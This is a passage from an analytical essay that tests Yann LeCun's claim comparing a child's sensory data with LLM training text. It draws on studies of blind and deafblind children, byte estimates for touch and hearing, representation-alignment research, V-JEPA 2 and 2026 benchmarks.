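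It is hard to separate the effects of missing vision from the effects of whatever caused the blindness. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson found an average vocabulary delay of 12.4 months in children with no light perception and 5.1 months in those with some. This is what we would expect if LeCun is right, since even a little vision seems to help. But the delay was also 12.1 months when the cause was in the optic nerve or brain and 3.9 months when it was in the eye, which suggests that the underlying condition matters. The sample was small, and neither difference was statistically significant.

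Most of the favourable studies excluded anyone with a known cognitive disability, and several recruited at the annual convention of the National Federation of the Blind, whose attendees may be unusually independent. The results therefore show what people can achieve without vision, not how the average blind child fares. That is enough to support the objection, because if vision were necessary for human-level intelligence, even selective recruitment could not have found blind adults who reason as well as sighted ones. Vision may still make the same abilities easier to acquire, as the toddlers' delays suggest. The studies also don't show that the delayed toddlers catch up, because the adults tested were different people.

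### Deafblind people

Critics sometimes take the objection further by citing Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear. Keller was six when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand in 1887, and she graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. In 1837, Samuel Gridley Howe began teaching Laura Bridgman, who was also deaf and blind, at a school for the blind in Boston, using everyday objects with raised-letter labels. Bridgman learned to read and to converse by finger spelling, and like Keller, she learned language almost entirely through touch.

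However, neither Keller nor Bridgman was deafblind from birth. Keller lost her sight and hearing at about 19 months, and Bridgman at about two years. By LeCun's 2025 method, 19 months of vision comes to about 4.6 × 10¹³ bytes, half the size of the LLM's training text. Keller had also heard people talk for a year and a half. Her case shows that a person can acquire most of an education without sight or hearing, but not that a child could do so without ever having seen or heard.

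People who are deafblind from birth would be a cleaner test if they didn't so often have other disabilities. *Language and communication development in preschool children with visual impairment*, a systematic review, describes a study of children with Usher and CHARGE syndromes, genetic conditions that can affect both sight and hearing. Problems with vision, hearing and movement had a compounding effect on the children's language and thinking. This fits the idea that each sense can partly substitute for another, and that development suffers more the fewer senses a child has. It could equally reflect the severity of the syndromes.

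### LeCun's reply about touch

LeCun briefly answered the objection at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that a four-year-old has seen as much data as the biggest LLM, "and for blind children, it's touch", as Brodsky reports in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. He seems to have meant that touch gives a blind child a comparable amount of data.

He gave no figure for touch, but his method for vision makes it possible to estimate one. The number of fibres comes from Corniani and Saal (2020), in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*, who combined counts of nerve fibres, recordings from human nerves, tissue samples and tests of how finely people can feel. They estimate that about 230,000 touch fibres supply a young adult's skin, 15% of them in the palms of the hands and 19% around the face and lips. At the rate LeCun now uses for the optic nerve,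 1 byte per second per fibre, the sum is:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 230,000 fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ bytes

This is about a ninth of his figure for vision and a seventh of his figure for the LLM's text. The uncertainty in the fibre count (200,000 to 270,000) makes little difference. The count leaves out the inside of the mouth, the slow fibres that respond to stroking, and the sensors in muscles and joints that register the body's position, which must matter to a child who learns by moving about. Doubling the total to allow for all of these would still leave it below a third of the figure for text.

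The rate per fibre is much less certain, since it is based on the eyes of guinea pigs. Touch would match the text if each fibre carried 6.8 bytes per second on average. That seems high, because about half of the fibres respond only while the skin is in motion. LeCun's reply would have worked with the figures he used in 2024. At 10 bytes per second per fibre, touch comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes, more than six times the text he was then counting. With the revised figures, which make vision and text about equal, touch provides much less data than either.

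Hearing adds little by this method. Corniani and Saal put the number of hair cells, which convert sound into nerve signals, at about 12,000 in each ear. At 1 byte per second each, they would supply 1.4 × 10¹² bytes by the age of four, raising the blind child's total by about a tenth. The auditory nerve may well carry more than that per cell, but touch and hearing together would equal the training text only if each hair cell supplied over 50 bytes per second.

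| Source | Channels | Bytes by age four | Relative to LLM text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 2 million fibres | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 |
| Touch | 230,000 fibres | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 0.15 |
| Hearing | 24,000 hair cells | 1.4 × 10¹² | 0.015 |
| Words heard, stored as text | – | 0.3 to 1.1 × 10⁸ | about 0.000001 |

LeCun could drop the claim about volume and say that touch is the right kind of data. Like vision, it is continuous and full of redundancy, and it changes in response to what the child does. A blind child who drops a cup feels it leave the hand, hears it land and can find it on the floor. Kelli's way of "looking" at things with her hands fits this reply. But the reply makes the number of bytes irrelevant. If a child can reach human-level intelligence on a seventh as many bytes as an LLM reads, the LLM's shortcomings can't be due to a lack of bytes.

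### The words a child hears

The last row of the table compares the words a child hears with the words in LLM training text. Estimates of the speech a child hears typically range from about 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 8 million to 28 million by the age of four. At LeCun's three bytes per token, that speech takes up roughly 30 to 110 megabytes. The 30 trillion tokens in his 2025 version contain about 22 trillion words, at least 800,000 times as many as the child has heard by four.

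Blind children therefore learn to talk without either of the large quantities in LeCun's comparison, since they get almost no visual data and about a millionth as much language as an LLM. Critics can fairly say that this refutes any account of intelligence based on the volume of visual data. It doesn't support the view that an LLM learns as a child does, though, because no child learns from as many words as an LLM needs. Something else must make up the difference, such as the other senses, the brain's inherited structure or a more efficient way of learning. Studies of blind children can't separate these because every blind child has all three.

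The objection from blind children counts against the idea that intelligence requires vision, and against using bytes to measure what a child learns. It doesn't show that a mind can develop without any senses, because no one in these studies lacked them all. Blind children handle objects, hear voices and move through rooms, and their parents and teachers respond to what they do. Even Keller first understood that things have names when Sullivan spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other.

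## From the byte count to the limits of text-only models

In September 2026, LeCun repeated the comparison in a keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference. According to an edited Chinese translation, Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he again estimated that the two totals were about equal, and concluded that text alone provides far too little information. Equal totals can't support that conclusion, because text would then fall short only if the child's data contained something that the text doesn't.

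The argument therefore also needs the premise that what the senses deliver is both necessary for human-level intelligence and absent from text. Premise 3 doesn't establish that it is necessary, because it describes how people get their knowledge, and a machine might get the same knowledge another way. LeCun relies on text's low bandwidth to show that it is absent from text, but comparing the sizes of two sources doesn't show whether one repeats the other's content. For example, a film takes up far more bytes than its screenplay, but someone could learn the plot from either.

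### The dispute over grounding

LeCun defended both halves on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024. He said that intelligence can't appear "without some grounding in some reality". Grounding is the tie between words and the things they refer to. He thought the reality could be a simulation, because any environment is much richer than what language can express. As an example of thought without words, he asked Fridman to imagine a water bottle rotated by 90 degrees. He argued that people plan physical tasks with mental models of this kind, and that animals learn everything they know without language.

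These examples show that a learner can build a world model without language, but the conclusion requires evidence that a learner can't build one from language, which they don't provide. When Fridman asked whether an LLM might already have a world model that covers driving and filling a dishwasher, and lack only the ability to handle visual data, LeCun's short answer was no.

The opposing view starts from the fact that people with working senses wrote nearly all the training text, and their knowledge of the world influenced which words they put together. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) attributes a strong version of this view to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggested that text may make other kinds of data redundant because the part of the world that matters to people shows up in language.

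Xie and Alanwar review the philosophical side of the dispute. Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads to more Chinese. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that text can teach those relations. Xie and Alanwar take a middle position and think a text-only model can recover which things are alike and how concepts combine, but has to infer what those things look or feel like. They compare such a model to a person born blind, although blind people also have touch and hearing.

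### Colour, space and physics

Early studies found that models can learn a good deal about relations between things from text. Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found that text-trained models' representations of colour words matched a map of colours based on human perception better than chance. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave place names to Llama 2, a family of text-only models, and used a linear formula to estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity.

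One of LeCun's predictions about physics is well known for having failed. In an earlier interview with Fridman in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. He believed that no text explains that the object moves too, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, text-trained chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves. People had discussed the example online by then, so one right answer proves little, but it is evidently hard to know what is missing from text.

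A broader test compares the inside of a language model with the inside of a vision model. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation of the world as they improve. If so, the missing premise is in trouble, because text would eventually lead to the same place as vision. The usual test takes 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture *i*, the vision model finds the ten most similar pictures, *Vᵢ*, and the language model finds the ten captions most similar to the picture's own, *Lᵢ*. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

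score = average over *i* of |*Vᵢ* ∩ *Lᵢ*| / 10

Identical lists would score 1 and random ones about 0.01. Koepke and colleagues measured 0.135 for one pair of models, but the score fell to 0.008 when the search covered 15 million pictures and captions. A larger collection offers closer matches, and the two models differ in which items they place closest. For a picture of a car, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models still agreed in larger collections. The researchers conclude that text and vision models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

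Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, report that agreement scores rose above 0.3 with clean, informative captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models trained on the same kind of data. Language models that did better on a general knowledge exam also agreed more with the vision model (a correlation of 0.66), but skill at grade-school mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement. These tests used only 1,024 pairs at a time, so the objection about fine detail still applies. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the remaining mismatch is a property of the data and will persist at any scale.

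*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, a JEPA trained on images and another trained on text learn the same representation up to a rotation. The main condition is that each learns from pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions of one photograph. An LLM learns from the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share the author's wording as well as the subject, so Balestriero and LeCun expect it to use part of its capacity to represent wording.

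They then trained a small text-only encoder on the text that accompanies 940 million web images. It scored 0.184 on the usual test, while the best of the LLMs they evaluated, with 660 times as many parameters, scored 0.154. The encoder read 116 billion tokens, which at LeCun's three bytes per token is 3.5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 0.4% of the text in his 2025 calculation. This is hard to reconcile with his statement to Fridman that language has "just not enough information", since the small encoder got closer to a vision model than the LLMs did, with far less text.

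The result is a limited defence of text. Each image came with three texts, and an AI captioner that takes images as input generated two of them. The proof assumes that a caption fully determines the scene, which real captions don't, and it doesn't cover models that predict the effects of actions. A score of 0.184 also means that the lists mostly differ. Text evidently carries more of the structure of the visual world than its bandwidth suggests, but nobody has shown that it carries the detail needed for physical tasks such as picking up a cup.

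### A million hours of video

If the volume of visual data explained what children know, a system with far more of it should do at least as well. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a team that included LeCun, trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video, about 60 times a four-year-old's waking hours. Most of the training used pictures of 256 × 256 pixels at about four frames per second. At three bytes per pixel, a million hours comes to:

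256 × 256 × 3 × 4 × 3.6 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is about 25 times LeCun's figure for the child, although raw pixels are more redundant than the signals in the optic nerve.

With a small classifier added, the system correctly labelled 77.3% of short clips that test understanding of motion. When it was shown people cooking, its five best guesses at what they would do one second later included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. It did worse when predicting further ahead.

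To control a robot arm, Assran and colleagues trained a second network on 62 hours of robot video and a record of the arm's movements. The system uses this network as its world model to compare possible movements, carries out the first step of the best plan, and then plans again. The researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each.

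| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% |

These are good results for so little robot data, and the best competing system scored at most 15% on the pick-and-place tasks. But the researchers gave their system photographs of the intermediate steps for those tasks, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Its errors also accumulate over long plans. A four-year-old can do far more, and more video may not close the gap, since going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised the average score on six recognition tests by only one percentage point.

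LeCun could reply that he never called visual data sufficient. He told Fridman that intelligence also requires persistent memory, reasoning and planning, so he can blame the rest of the architecture. He could also point out that a child sees the effects of its own actions, while internet video shows other people's. The 62 hours of robot data support this second reply, since the system couldn't control a robot arm without them. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the amount of visual data a minor part of the explanation.

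LeCun's ECCV talk also complicates the reply about action. He said that infants learn basic physics largely by observation, and that before three months they can barely affect the world. He said that at around nine months they come to understand that unsupported objects fall. By his estimate of waking time, a nine-month-old has been awake for about 3,000 hours, roughly 0.3% of the length of the video that V-JEPA 2 learned from.

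### One child's head camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested what a network can learn from a small part of one child's visual input. They used 61 hours of video from a camera worn on the child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and trained the network to match video frames with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures from the child's recordings, the network chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. With photographs of isolated objects it had not seen before, it was right only about 35% of the time.

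That is less than 0.4% of the waking hours in LeCun's calculation. The 2023 study *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* used about 200 hours, also from one child and without any words. Its best networks performed on average about 70% as well as a strong network trained on a standard collection of photographs. A learner can therefore acquire some visual categories, and the link between a word and what it refers to, from a tiny fraction of 10¹⁴ bytes. This supports LeCun's claim that grounding matters but weakens his claim that the volume of data does. However, the tests mostly cover naming and recognizing things, a small part of what a toddler knows.

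The byte count leaves out both the child's choices of what to look at and pick up, which shaped these recordings, and the structure the child inherited. LeCun noted at ECCV that babies track faces almost from birth, before they have had time to learn much from visual data. So even a large difference in learning between a child and an LLM need not come from their data.

### Mathematics and the physical world in 2026

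AI systems now do research-level mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis as an example of recent progress, and contrasts it with models' mistakes on questions that most people find easy. One of its 544 questions asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The researchers kept only questions built from ones that some model had failed, so the exam exaggerates how often models make such mistakes. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

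Neither the successes nor the failures test LeCun's conclusion directly, because the leading models learn from images as well as text. Their mathematical proofs and counting errors therefore don't show what a model can or can't learn from text alone. DeepSeekMath-V2, a text-only model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, is closer to a direct test. It reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, so advanced mathematical reasoning evidently doesn't require training on visual data.

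Physical tasks are harder for current systems. In April 2026, LeCun called these systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (quoted in Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on 456 hard tasks with simulated robots. The best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% with only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, no restarts. With full information about the simulation and unlimited restarts, its success rate rose from 30% to 77% on the 391 tasks tested both ways.

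An agent that succeeds on a third of a deliberately hard set is far from helpless. But restarts helped it more than exact information about the objects did. This fits LeCun's diagnosis that LLMs lack the ability to predict what their actions will do, since an agent that can start again doesn't need to predict this correctly.

LeCun has adjusted his account of what LLMs can do. In 2024, he told Fridman that they "can't really reason". In Seoul in October 2026, he said that predicting the next word works very well for coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is far less predictable, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026). At the same event, he said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

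At ECCV, LeCun still maintained that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, however well models score in mathematics and coding. But he now bases this conclusion on fewer abilities, mainly physical competence and the speed of learning something new. In the same talk, he defined intelligence as the ability to pick up new tasks quickly, and gave the example of a 17-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours.

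If human-level intelligence includes everything a person can do, the limits of current robots give LeCun good grounds for saying that AI hasn't reached it. But those limits don't show that training on text is the reason. As he told the same audience, developers have billions of hours of driving data from cameras and other sensors, along with the actions of expert drivers, and still haven't built a car that can drive itself everywhere.
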